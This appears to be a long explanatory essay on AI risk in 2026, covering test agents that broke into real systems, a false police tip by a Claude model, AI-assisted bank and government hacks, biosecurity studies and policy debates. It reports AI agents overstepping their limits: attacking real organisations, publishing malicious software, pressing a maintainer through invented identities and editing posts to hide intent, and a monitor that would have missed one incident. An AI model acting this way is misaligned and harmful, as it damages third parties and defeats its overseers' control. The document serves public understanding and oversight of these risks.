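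Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Mythos 5 overstepped in about one in five of its 43 runs. An average over all 122 runs greatly understates how often this model did so.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project, software that volunteers maintain in public. It researched the maintainers and used several invented identities to press one of them to approve the code. When somebody objected to the proposal, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer refused. Another agent left public notes offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used what it had left.

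AISI had given the agents internet access to download tools, so they had not escaped. It had also switched off the developers' filters against hacking, as it usually did in such tests. It had accepted the risk with earlier, weaker models and had not reconsidered quickly enough as the models improved. AISI had not told the agents to leave real people alone, because it had not thought that a model trained to behave well would need that instruction.

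AISI's security team spotted unusual traffic on the morning of 28 July and ended every run within about an hour. Because the intervention succeeded, the case remains one of unauthorised action. But the activity had begun on 25 July, and the alert came from general network monitoring because nobody was watching the test as it ran. AISI found no real-world harm, but wrote that in several cases "the margin between failure and success was narrow". It gave much of the credit for avoiding harm to the maintainer and to a member of the public who had opened a suspicious file in a secure environment.

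One cause was that AISI had mistakenly given the agents the wrong instructions in some runs, which made the task look impossible without going outside its limits. But agents also overstepped in runs where they had the right instructions. AISI is not yet sure when the agents reasoned as if the people they contacted were real, and it cannot say how likely such behaviour is elsewhere.

### Anthropic's report of October

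The third disclosure, which Anthropic made on 9 October, involved more routine work. It reported that Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, including federal, state and local government sites, during tests and internal use. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* describes the cases. One model exploited a flaw in a university's server after an error in a public analysis tool had blocked its calculation. Two cases involved public data that normally carries a fee. An unreleased model submitted a real government form instead of filling in a practice copy. Claude Haiku 4.5 was told to stop before submitting a form, but it submitted several by mistake because it expected one more confirmation page.

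Claude Haiku 4.5 was also responsible for the false police tip. At 11:27 pm on 18 July, it was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages when it reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder. It filled in the tip form, writing that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description in the area", though the page contained no description of a suspect. Anthropic had told the model never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive. But the company admitted that "the instructions did not rule out form submissions" (quoted in The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*).

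The same model had recognised Anthropic's staged murder plots as tests a year earlier. Anthropic thinks the model was producing sample text and not trying to deceive anyone, which seems plausible, since it left the name and contact fields blank. On the scale, the tip was a wrong output that became an unauthorised action when the model submitted it.

An Anthropic AI model sent a fake murder tip to Philadelphia police, and nobody could have stopped it because nobody knew. Anthropic found the tip on 28 September and told the police on 7 October, 81 days after it was sent. The police website had marked the tip as spam and no detective ever saw it, but the department still called the delay "unacceptable" (Khaleej Times, *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police*, 2026). Anthropic described the real-world impact of all these cases as minimal. The White House took a harsher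 view, citing "unauthorised and fraudulent use of government and other systems" in a statement quoted in Ghaffary's *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites*. Officials said that companies must now report such incidents to those affected.

Both descriptions are fair. The tip did no damage, but Anthropic took more than two months to find it, and a more convincing false tip could have wasted detectives' time that whole time. Anthropic has since cut off live internet access for all its internal tests.

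### The case for playing these incidents down

A sceptic has several reasons not to treat any of this as loss of control. The two most serious incidents happened in hacking tests, with safeguards deliberately weakened and some tasks nearly impossible. When OpenAI repeated its test with the instructions and tools that ChatGPT normally has, the tendency to attack infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold. The agents were also not pursuing goals of their own. *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out of a secure test* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026) reported that OpenAI's first statement described them as "hyperfocused" on solving ExploitGym, and Fortune (2026) wrote that the AI was "just completing a task".

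The sceptic's best example is a set of incidents that Anthropic found after OpenAI's disclosure, when it reviewed about 141,000 of its own cybersecurity test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with its testing partner had left the test environment online. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) names the partner as Irregular. The incidents support the sceptic because, if an agent attacks a real company believing it to be part of a test exercise, the fault seems to lie in the test setup. At the time, Anthropic thought these cases were closer to operational failures than to misalignment.

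By September Anthropic had changed its mind, having found a fourth incident, from January, and studied the first three more closely. In the worst incident, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public library from which programmers install code. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used what it obtained from one of them to get into a security company's database. In its written reasoning, the model repeatedly described all this as a simulation. Anthropic's researchers then re-ran the episode from various points, editing the evidence to make it clearer that the targets were real. The model acknowledged a greater chance of harm but mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous.

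Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning was biased towards whatever allowed it to finish the task, and that it was reckless about the consequences. Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed it was an acceptable target because it shared a name with the fictional company in the exercise, and deleted some of its records. A third, unreleased model stopped when it realised its target was real, although it continued in most re-runs. In some cases the models tried to stop the exercise. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 found no way to abort its task and then broke into other organisations' systems.

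These findings weaken the explanation that a misconfigured environment caused the incidents, but do not refute it. Anthropic still thinks that none of the four would have happened if the environment had been offline as intended, and that such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use. It found no concealment, no cooperation between agents and no goal beyond the assigned task. A wider search, which began with 481 million transcripts, found no other case as serious. All four incidents count as unauthorised action on the scale, because nobody noticed them in time to try to intervene.

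But a contractor's mistake is also a likely way for people to lose control of something. The incidents of 2026 began with a misunderstanding between two companies, an alert that staff judged unimportant, and an incomplete list of forbidden actions. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic admits that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the set-up of the test environment. When that failed, little protection remained except the model's own restraint. It is also little comfort that safeguards were off for a test, since the Chernobyl reactor exploded in 1986 during a safety test for which operators had disabled some of its protections.

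The conditions were not unusual either, since developers and government testers routinely weaken safeguards to learn what a model can do before its public release. So the people with the most capable models often run them with the least protection. Based on its own incident, AISI warned that harm may come from agents in research settings as well as from [people who misuse public models](#).

The agents were working on assigned tasks, and nothing in these records suggests that they hated humanity or wanted to be free. This counts against the film-like scenario. But the argument about the coffee machine doesn't depend on either motive, and the agents got around people's restrictions much as it predicts.

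### Schneier's genie

Schneier takes a position between the two. AISI published the exact instructions it gave the agents. After reading them, Schneier concluded in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* that the models "didn't break any rules" but found loopholes, like a genie that grants a wish exactly as worded. A reader commenting on his post pointed to a line in the instructions telling the agents not to give up if their first approach failed.

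The comparison fits the police tip well, and it suggests an easy remedy, which is to write better instructions. Some of Anthropic's evidence supports him. When researchers added clues that the attack was unauthorised, Claude Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often. Anthropic now asks its testing partners to phrase limits as orders ("you should not access the internet") instead of as descriptions that may be false.

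It fits the other cases less well. OpenAI's agents got past the technical restrictions they were working under. In AISI's test, an agent edited its posts afterwards to look innocent, which it wouldn't have needed to do if it had merely found a gap in the rules. And no set of rules can cover everything a decent person wouldn't do. A human security tester knows without being told that the job doesn't include inventing colleagues to bully a stranger.

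Schneier does not think loopholes excuse anyone. He asked why the authorities had not charged OpenAI under America's main anti-hacking law, and how its case differed from the Morris worm, a student's experiment that escaped onto the early internet in 1988 and disabled thousands of computers. A court convicted the student, Robert Morris, under the same law, even though he had not meant to cause such damage. On this view, talk of "rogue" AI understates a company's responsibility. But a company can be fully responsible for an agent it failed to control, so blaming OpenAI does not settle whether it had lost control.

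These incidents don't show how often AI systems will act against their operators' wishes. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *OpenAI’s disconcerting hack of HuggingFace*, expects more of them, and so does OpenAI, which called its own case a "warning shot". Kahn and Forlini also quote the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who thinks AI models are "ultimately uncontrollable". That goes well beyond the evidence, since the agents in both July tests stopped when staff shut them down. Newer models did better in Anthropic's simulated repeat of the Mythos 5 case. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two later models did so about 30% of the time. But one of Anthropic's new monitoring systems would have missed the original incident, because it accepted the model's mistaken conclusion that nothing was real.

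### The school in Minab

All these cases involve agents that did too much. Loss of control can also be passive, when people don't check an AI system's work enough. The most serious case that may fit this description occurred during the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026. Maven, an AI-enabled targeting system from the American company Palantir, helped to strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, and one strike hit a school in the city of Minab and killed about 120 children.

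The causes are still disputed. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) describes press reports, citing US officials, that blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI, and says the Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November 2026. According to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026), Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike, and that a human makes the final decision.

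Outdated intelligence can lead to deadly strikes even when no AI is involved. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because the CIA had put the wrong building on a target list and its databases did not show the embassy's new address. If outdated records alone explain Minab, it was a similar mistake and not an example of loss of control.

The case looks different if officers relied too heavily on the system. A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds. Because many people work on targets at the same time, we can tell from that rate how much checking there was to do, but not how long anyone spent on the school. Even if Amodei's point about the human decision is correct, it would not settle the matter, since the lender's staff also approved its loans. The answer depends on whether the person deciding had the time, information and inclination to say no, and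 only the military's own records can show that.

At worst, Maven produced a wrong output, the lowest step on the scale, and people acted on it. Even then, it did nothing its operators had forbidden. None of the other cases killed anyone.

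## What harm are people already doing with AI?

Criminals and hostile states deliberately use AI agents similar to those that broke into other people's systems in July 2026. Cyberattacks are the best-documented form of this misuse because they leave traces that investigators can examine. But officials have called some attacks AI-enabled before anyone knew how much difference AI had made.

### The South Korean bank breaches

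The clearest case came to light on 30 September 2026. Someone had taken the names, incomes and borrowing limits of about 25,000 customers of Shinhan Bank, one of South Korea's largest banks. Two weeks later, regulators had counted 16 affected financial firms and about 100,000 exposed records, according to *AI-driven cyberattacks hit 16 financial firms, expose 100,000 records* (Park, 2026).

The attacker used ARTEX, a free tool that connects to AI models and searches networks for weaknesses. It tries one way in, then uses the result to choose what to try next. Companies run such tools against their own systems to find flaws before criminals do. The Business Times' *China-based suspect in South Korea bank hacks used AI, Claude tools* (2026) reports that ARTEX's download page tells users not to try it on live systems or websites.

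The American security firm CrowdStrike found a copy of ARTEX on the attacker's server, running mainly on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks* (2026), the attacker also left session histories from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, in folders that anyone could open. The attacker had asked Claude for help finding groups that trade in stolen Korean data. These records are direct evidence that the attacker used AI and was a person seeking money.

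AI mostly added speed to the attacks on Korean banks. Lim Jong-in, a security professor at Korea University, says in Lee Hyo-jin's *How AI emerged as new threat in Korea's bank hacking crisis* (2026) that human hackers would have needed weeks, if not months, for attacks on this scale, which took days. The attacker got in by ordinary means. The Korea Times' *AI-powered attacks on banks expose technological lag in Korea's financial cyber defenses* (2026) reports that the attacker avoided the banks' core networks and probed systems that contractors and loan agents use, probably with passwords from earlier leaks. The banks were also slow to detect the breaches. Shinhan took more than 15 hours and KB Kookmin Bank almost 68, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *From banks to lenders, suspected AI hacks expose cracks*. The damage was small compared with a 2025 breach at the online retailer Coupang,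 which affected 33 million people.

South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, said that people can now hack with ease "even without specialized skills", according to *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks* (Smalley, 2026). Britain's security minister also said, in *Security Minister's speech to CYBERUK 2026* (Jarvis, 2026), that AI was "lowering the barrier to entry".

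A separate Korean case gives this idea partial support. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Seven arrested for using generative AI to hack 90 organizations* reports that police in Seoul arrested seven people for allegedly hacking about 90 organisations and stealing 8.2 million records. The alleged ringleader had no degree in computing, and police think he learned from blogs and YouTube. But he had worked in security testing, and the attacks had been going on for almost a year before he began to use AI heavily and greatly expanded them. AI seems to have made a working criminal more productive, but the case is weaker evidence that it can turn a complete beginner into a hacker.

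### The attack on the Department for Work and Pensions

On the night of 26 November 2026, Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, which pays pensions and benefits to millions of people, detected someone trying to get into its systems. It took a range of services offline as a precaution, and several were still down two days later, according to *U.K.'s biggest-spending government department confirms it was hit by a cyberattack* (Pylas, 2026). Payments continued, and the department said it had no evidence that the attackers had obtained personal details.

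On 30 November Burnham told MPs that this was "an attack enabled using AI tools". He based this on the "speed and nature of the activity", as quoted in LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause 'significant harm' without new rules*. The government has named neither the attackers nor the tools, and IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* (2026) cautions against treating the government's assessment as a completed forensic finding. Speed alone is poor evidence of AI, since the Slammer worm, a tiny program that used no AI, infected most of the vulnerable computers on the internet within ten minutes in 2003. The "nature" of the activity might be better evidence, if it means that the attacker changed tactics in response to each result, but Burnham did not elaborate.

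So nobody outside the investigation can say what AI added in this case. In other attacks on British organisations since September, the NCSC found that attackers exploited familiar weaknesses and that AI gave them no abilities ordinary attackers lacked, according to IBTimes UK. AI made the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. This matters to defenders because an attacker who spends almost nothing on each attempt can try every possible way in.

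Burnham also told MPs that organisations had reported more AI-assisted attacks to the NCSC in November than in the previous six months combined. He gave no figures, and eleven reports in November after ten in the previous six months would fit his statement. The count also depends on victims recognising that an attack used AI. On 24 November, the NCSC published advice on recognising such attacks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools*. This was too late to explain much of November's rise, but publicity about the Korean breaches could also have helped victims recognise AI-assisted attacks. Still, a real increase seems likely, because tools such as ARTEX are new, free and already widespread.

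More attacks do not necessarily mean more serious ones. In the year to August 2026, the NCSC received 1,831 reports and classed 80 incidents as nationally significant, according to ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'* (2026). Jarvis had put the previous year's number of nationally significant incidents at over 200. If the NCSC counted both years the same way, serious incidents fell by more than half while attackers were adopting AI. But the year ended just before the surge, so the next annual figures will be a better test.

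### The Binance theft

The most costly of these attacks is the one where it is least clear how much AI mattered. On 29 October 2026, thieves took cryptocurrency worth about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. Binance later froze or intercepted about $2.85 billion of it. The FBI blamed North Korea, which denies responsibility.

The Block's *Binance says hackers used fake job interview, internal AI tool* (2026) is based on the company's own account of the theft. In June an engineer trying to install an AI coding tool downloaded tampered software instead. Binance noticed and replaced his computer, but by then the attackers had learned who his colleagues were. In September they posed as executives of a fake company, interviewed another engineer for a job and gave him a programming exercise that infected his work computer. On 20 October they used that computer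 and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take over two more engineers' machines. On one of those machines they found a permission to install software on Binance's systems, which they used nine days later to start the theft.

Nick Carlsen of TRM Labs, a company that traces cryptocurrency, thinks the group's novel techniques suggest that it uses AI extensively, according to The Straits Times' *North Korea's hackers supercharge crypto heists with AI skills* (2026). The security executive Ori Segal takes a narrower view in an interview summarised in UA.News' *Expert says Binance's internal AI was used in hack*. He says that the fake recruiter, the malicious file, the reused credentials and the overly broad permissions did not require a language model, and that the new element was that the attackers turned the victim's own AI against it.

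Segal and Carlsen are partly answering different questions, since attackers can use AI to prepare a theft and also hijack the AI they find once they get in. But Segal's view fits the public evidence better. Carlsen infers the use of AI from the quality of the work, but this group was already skilled enough to steal $1.5 billion from another exchange in 2025. He also calls the human side of its attacks the group's "bread and butter".

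The thieves used Binance's tool to get from one computer to two others. Mynavi News' *Binance、約1兆円規模の暗号資産被害の手口を公表* (2026) notes that Binance's first report does not specify which of the tool's functions they abused. Without that detail, we can't tell whether they could easily have found another route.

### Fraud and impersonation

Fraud is more common than any of this. AI lets a fraudster imitate the voice of a victim's relative from a short recording, or write fluently in a language he doesn't speak. In its annual report for 2025, the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center counted about 22,000 complaints that involved AI, with losses of about $893 million. That is around 4% of the nearly $21 billion that people reported losing to internet crime that year. The true share could be much higher, because a victim of a good imitation may never learn that it was made with AI. But some of these frauds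 would have worked without AI.

### Terrorism

McCallum did not say how many terrorists MI5 had caught trying to use AI, or name any attack that AI had made possible. A US case gives some idea of what such use looks like. In May 2025 a man bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, killing himself and injuring four other people. Prosecutors said he had researched explosives with an AI chat program. He also needed materials, and prosecutors accused another man of sending him large quantities of an explosive ingredient. Terrorists built similar bombs long before chatbots existed, so AI may have saved him time without giving him anything he couldn't have found elsewhere.

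A British case suggests that a chatbot can also contribute to harm by encouraging a user, even if it teaches them no skill. On Christmas Day 2021, Jaswant Singh Chail entered the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow, intending to kill Queen Elizabeth II. He had told a chatbot, which he regarded as his girlfriend, that he was an assassin, and it had replied that it was impressed, where a friend might have called the police.

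McCallum gave most weight to AI-enabled biological attacks, which have not yet happened.

### Can AI help a beginner to make a biological weapon?

Researchers can't test this directly, so they give volunteers safer tasks that call for similar knowledge or skills. One of the most realistic trials took place between June and August 2025. Shen Zhou Hong and colleagues at the research group Active Site recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly assigned them to use either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. The volunteers worked in a real laboratory on tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence.

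Only 5.2% of participants with AI and 6.6% of those without it completed the core tasks. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, most clearly at growing cells, where 69% succeeded compared with 55%. None of these differences was statistically significant. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.6. These results make a dramatic effect unlikely for beginners using the models of mid-2025, but a substantial one remains possible.

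AI helps much more with desk work. In a study from early 2026, Chen Bo Calvin Zhang and colleagues gave beginners biology problems relevant to biosecurity, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI models were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. Beginners with AI also beat experts on three of the four tests for which expert scores were available. About 90% of the beginners with AI reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. Two years earlier, OpenAI ran a similar trial of GPT-4 with 100 people and found only slight gains, too small to be statistically reliable. The two studies set different problems, but the contrast suggests rapid progress.

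The gap between desk and laboratory results fits Filippa Lentzos's view that AI amplifies existing expertise. Someone can get a perfect explanation of a procedure from a model and still contaminate the sample. But these results may already understate the danger, because AI models have improved greatly since mid-2025, and a serious group would have more time, money and training than the volunteers. There is good evidence that AI gives beginners knowledge they would struggle to find on their own, but not that this knowledge enables them to make a weapon.

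### Why bioweapons sound more realistic than loss of control

AI-enabled bioweapons, like catastrophic loss of control, have not materialised. But officials treat bioweapons as a realistic case to plan for, and seldom feel obliged to explain that they are not a Hollywood scenario.

People have tried to use biological weapons before. In the early 1990s the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which had plenty of money and some trained scientists, tried and failed to attack Tokyo with botulinum toxin and anthrax. It then turned to nerve gas, and killed more than a dozen people on the city's underground in 1995. In 2001 anthrax sent through the American post killed five people, and the FBI eventually concluded that a government biodefence scientist had sent it. Planners therefore know what kind of people might attempt this and why, and they can ask fairly precisely whether AI would have got Aum past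 the obstacles that defeated it.

Governments are also already organised to deal with bioweapons. MI5 and the police watch people who might want them, health agencies look for unusual outbreaks, and a 1972 treaty bans the weapons. Responsibility for cyberattacks falls even more clearly to the NCSC, which knows the threat well enough to forecast it. It is less clear who is responsible for dealing with an AI agent that has escaped from a laboratory's test.

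People have tried to make bioweapons before, which is evidence that somebody will try again with AI's help. Having an agency in charge of biological threats makes them easier to plan for, but it isn't evidence that an attack is likely. Loss of control also has a record, since AI agents got past their operators' restrictions several times in 2026, while nobody has documented even a small biological attack that AI made possible. Neither those incidents nor Aum's attempts with anthrax came close to catastrophe.

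Existing agencies can also expand their work to cover AI systems. After the July incidents, the NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, called for "real-time oversight" of AI systems and clear plans for when something unexpected happens. He could treat this as a job for his agency partly because AI agents that break into computers look so much like hackers.

### Who, or what, is attacking?

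In the first hours of an attack by AI agents, the victim may be unable to tell whether a person is directing them or they are acting against their operators' wishes. Hugging Face announced its break-in before it knew that the intruders were OpenAI's test agents. The Business Times reports that an OpenAI agent breached an Australian government health statistics portal in June 2026 and that Australia made the breach public only in September.

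The victim of a break-in by an AI agent may not be able to tell whether anyone ordered it. Lee Kwang-hyung, a former president of the Korean university KAIST, explains in *AI is knocking on banks' doors* that a bank has records of logins, requests for information and programs that ran, but can't readily see the instructions behind them. Suppose a criminal tells an agent to break into a bank, while a researcher's agent gets into the same bank looking for a test answer. Both agents may scan the same servers and try the same stolen passwords. They differ in what their operators asked for, which the bank has no record of.

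The NCSC advises organisations to plant false passwords and other tripwires where no legitimate user would go, which can reveal an automated intruder and slow it down. This kind of monitoring may show that the intruder is an AI agent, but not whether anybody sent it.

To find that out, investigators usually need evidence from the attacker's side. In Korea they had it because the attacker left the session histories exposed, but they still learned surprisingly little. Lee Hyo-jin (2026) reports in *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks* that police had traced 28 internet addresses, most of which the attacker had used as cover. A CV in one session gave an age of 26, but the user had earlier entered a birth date that would make the person 19. A man who answered a phone number from CrowdStrike's report told Reuters that he knew nothing about it. CrowdStrike had only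 "moderate confidence" that the attacker spoke Chinese and wanted money, and police did not yet know whether they were looking for one person or a group. Lim warned against blaming China just because the attacker used a Chinese tool, since anybody can download it.

The company that runs an AI model may have records of what its users asked for, but a criminal can download an open model and run it privately, leaving no such records with anyone else. Attackers are also doing less of the work themselves. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed a spying campaign that it blamed on a Chinese state-sponsored group, and estimated that AI had done 80–90% of the work. Anthropic expects the most dangerous attackers to stand out by the software they build around a model, which lets the model carry out one stage of an attack after another. With good enough software, a person might only need to give one instruction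 at the start.

An attacker's later behaviour sometimes shows whether a person directed the attack or an AI system acted on its own. A ransom note or stolen data on a criminal market points to a person who wants money. But spies don't send ransom notes, and thieves may wait weeks before selling anything. Those responsible may also have reasons to mislead investigators. A company whose agent has escaped might prefer to blame hackers, and a hacker might want an attack to look like someone else's failed experiment.

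The first step is much the same in every case. The victim cuts off the intruder's access, as the Department for Work and Pensions did. After that, it matters whether the intruder is a stray agent, because the quickest way to stop one may be to call the company that runs it. In August 2026 the NCSC advised organisations to make it as easy as possible for others to trace an agent's activity back to them, and to be able to "pull the plug" at once, according to Professional Security's *NCSC, comments on agentic AI*. Criminals will ignore this advice, and an agent that has got around its restrictions may not carry a label identifying its operator. But if most legitimate agents were labelled, victims could identify some stray ones within minutes.

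## Should governments deal with present harms before loss of control?

Present harms already have victims, including the 25,000 Shinhan Bank customers whose details a thief took in 2026 and the people hurt by AI-assisted fraud. No catastrophic loss of control has happened yet. In June 2023 *Nature* published an editorial headlined "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender made a similar case that year in *Scientific American*, pointing to wrongful arrests and deepfake pornography.

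Their argument has two premises, that governments should act first where they have evidence of harm, and that staff and money spent on one danger are not available for another. The first premise makes sense when the harms are of similar size, but less so when they are not. Britain inspects its nuclear power stations closely, although house fires have killed far more of its people. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to the *Nature* editorial, takes its title from the idea that the bigger the possible harm, the lower the bar for taking it seriously.

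Some harms that were once speculative have also now been documented. Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the international safety report, said in Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026) that a number of concerns "were only theoretical until this year". Five months later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. A government that puts documented harms first now has to include small failures of control.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objected to the phrase "loss of human control" after OpenAI's disclosure. According to Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack*, she thought people were confusing autonomy with a faulty reward, on a task that the AI "was directed and given access to do". OpenAI did set the task, but it had not meant to give the agents internet access, and its first fix failed. A faulty reward may explain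 why OpenAI lost control of its agents, so it doesn't show that the phrase is wrong.

### Will AI spread slowly enough for institutions to adapt?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have made the most developed case for relying on ordinary policy. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI will transform society over decades, as electricity did. They distinguish inventing a method from building products that use it and from getting people to adopt those products. A laboratory may build a model this year that reads X-rays well, but patients won't benefit until a company turns it into a product, a regulator approves it and radiologists change how they work.

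These delays give governments time. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) say that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, not when companies develop it, so institutions have many chances to step in. They want governments to invest in resilience, the capacity to cope with harms that nobody predicted. They don't consider "normal" AI harmless, but they think people can stay in control of it without drastic policies. They think that adopting such policies for fear of superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) would make things much worse if AI turned out to be normal.

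Slow adoption does little to protect against criminals. As Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to adopt anything. The thief who stole the Korean banks' data only had to download a free tool. For protection against misuse, Narayanan and Kapoor rely on defenders being able to keep up with attackers.

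The incidents of July 2026 were a bigger problem for the theory, because OpenAI had not yet released the model that did most of the damage. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, admit that they had paid too little attention to risks during development and testing. They had been "too confident that companies would take basic control precautions", and had underestimated how quickly AI could improve at particular skills such as hacking. These concessions matter because a government would have little reason to look inside a laboratory, where these incidents started, if harm began only with deployment.

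They have kept the rest of their view. They see the incidents mainly as security failures and want companies to be liable for what their agents do. They also think extra money would do more good spent on restraining agents from outside than on alignment, the attempt to make AI systems behave as people intend. They point out that the dangerous behaviour came to light while agents were still bad at hiding what they had done and far from causing serious harm, as one would expect if AI improves gradually. The record of 2026 partly supports them, but it contains only the incidents that people noticed, and Anthropic took more than two months to find even a clumsy false tip to the police.

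Narayanan and Kapoor's best-known opponents are the AI Futures Project, who wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI progress is extremely fast. Their *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* predicts that AI will enter a loop of recursive self-improvement within 2 to 10 years, producing models so capable that today's judgements about what AI can't do would no longer matter. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the main limits lie outside the AI system, because however well it redesigns itself, it will still need data from the real world and people willing to let it act.

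They add that their whole thesis might be wrong, and in a passage reproduced in Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they say "it is more likely that we're wrong if RSI [recursive self-improvement] is achieved". So the two camps agree that recursive self-improvement would count against the slower view, and governments can watch for it. The figures in AISI's November letter suggest it has come closer, but AI that does part of a company's research under supervision is still some way from improving itself without people.

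### Failures that nobody can undo

Governments usually learn from their failures. After a plane crash, investigators find the cause, regulators change a rule and later flights are safer. Founding Fuel's *Why AI Needs a New Safety Architecture* (2026) summarises a report arguing that the most extreme AI failures could be too catastrophic and irreversible to learn from in this way.

Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI and joined its board in September 2026, fears such a failure. If people build superintelligence without more robust alignment, he wrote, "I expect we will permanently lose control of it". He added that most people could then die, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). The Labour MP Alex Sobel is more certain than Christiano, though nobody has been able to test his claim. In PoliticsHome's *Britain should lead a global ban on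 superintelligent AI*, he says of a superintelligence built with anything like today's methods that "nobody will control it once it exists". Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that superintelligence, as people usually describe it, is a coherent idea.

Loss of control could be permanent even without superintelligence, if ordinary AI agents spread the way computer viruses have. But a government could reasonably rank that kind of chronic nuisance below bank fraud, because a permanent danger should take priority only if it is also very bad.

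Narayanan and Kapoor's best reply is that government powers are hard to reverse too. They call a measure extraordinary to the extent that it anticipates a harm nobody has demonstrated, restricts people who wouldn't cause that harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking. A law requiring a licence for every powerful model would do at least the first two. They expect governments that take such measures to need wider and wider controls as other developers catch up, and to end with "a permanent expansion of government powers".

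This is a strong objection to licensing or a ban but a weak one to contingency planning, since a list of people to phone when an agent escapes restricts nobody. However, the argument from irreversibility also limits the value of such a list. An emergency plan that begins after an irreversible failure comes too late, so planning has to help prevent the failure or catch it while someone can still intervene.

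### How much warning would there be?

Preparation may also take longer than the warning allows. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* says that waiting for definitive evidence "may itself carry risks". A year passed between McCallum's call for preparation and his announcement of AITAC. If the length of tasks that agents can complete kept doubling every seven months, it roughly tripled in that year.

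With misuse, governments may get a short warning. A leading company builds a model with a dangerous ability, and some time passes before criminals can download one that is nearly as good. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner calls this gap an "adaptation buffer", in which defenders know what is coming and can prepare. Narayanan and Kapoor think the buffer lasts a few months at most.

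With loss of control, there may be no delay between a model's creation and the first risk of harm, because the first people exposed to a new model are those who build and test it. Preparations for an accident during testing therefore have to be in place before the model exists.

Planners who prepare this early may prepare for the wrong thing. Narayanan and Kapoor compare the present with the start of the Industrial Revolution, when it would have been useful to think about what an industrial world might look like but futile to try to predict electricity or computers. A plan from early 2023, when most people knew AI as a chatbot, would probably have included little about hundreds of agents sharing a message board. This is a good reason to keep early plans cheap and general, but not a reason to go without them.

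### What are the insiders' odds worth?

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, after three years of research there and at OpenAI. He wrote on X that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, said Coxon was correct and put the chance of that at more than 10% within ten years. Hubinger thought Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Coxon's post had more than 150 million views within two days, according to *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* (Forlini, 2026).

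Other prominent people had already given similar odds. Axios reports that Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work that led to modern AI, has put the chance of extinction at 10–20%, and that Elon Musk has put it as high as 20%. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", a broader category that includes outcomes short of extinction.

Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) is the strongest case against using these probabilities. Forecasters of extinction caused by AI have neither comparable cases nor a reliable theory, so they have to rely on judgement. An insurer, by contrast, can estimate your chance of a car accident from the records of thousands of similar drivers. Astronomers have never seen an asteroid wipe out a civilisation, but they can use physics and records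 of many small impacts to estimate how often large ones should occur.

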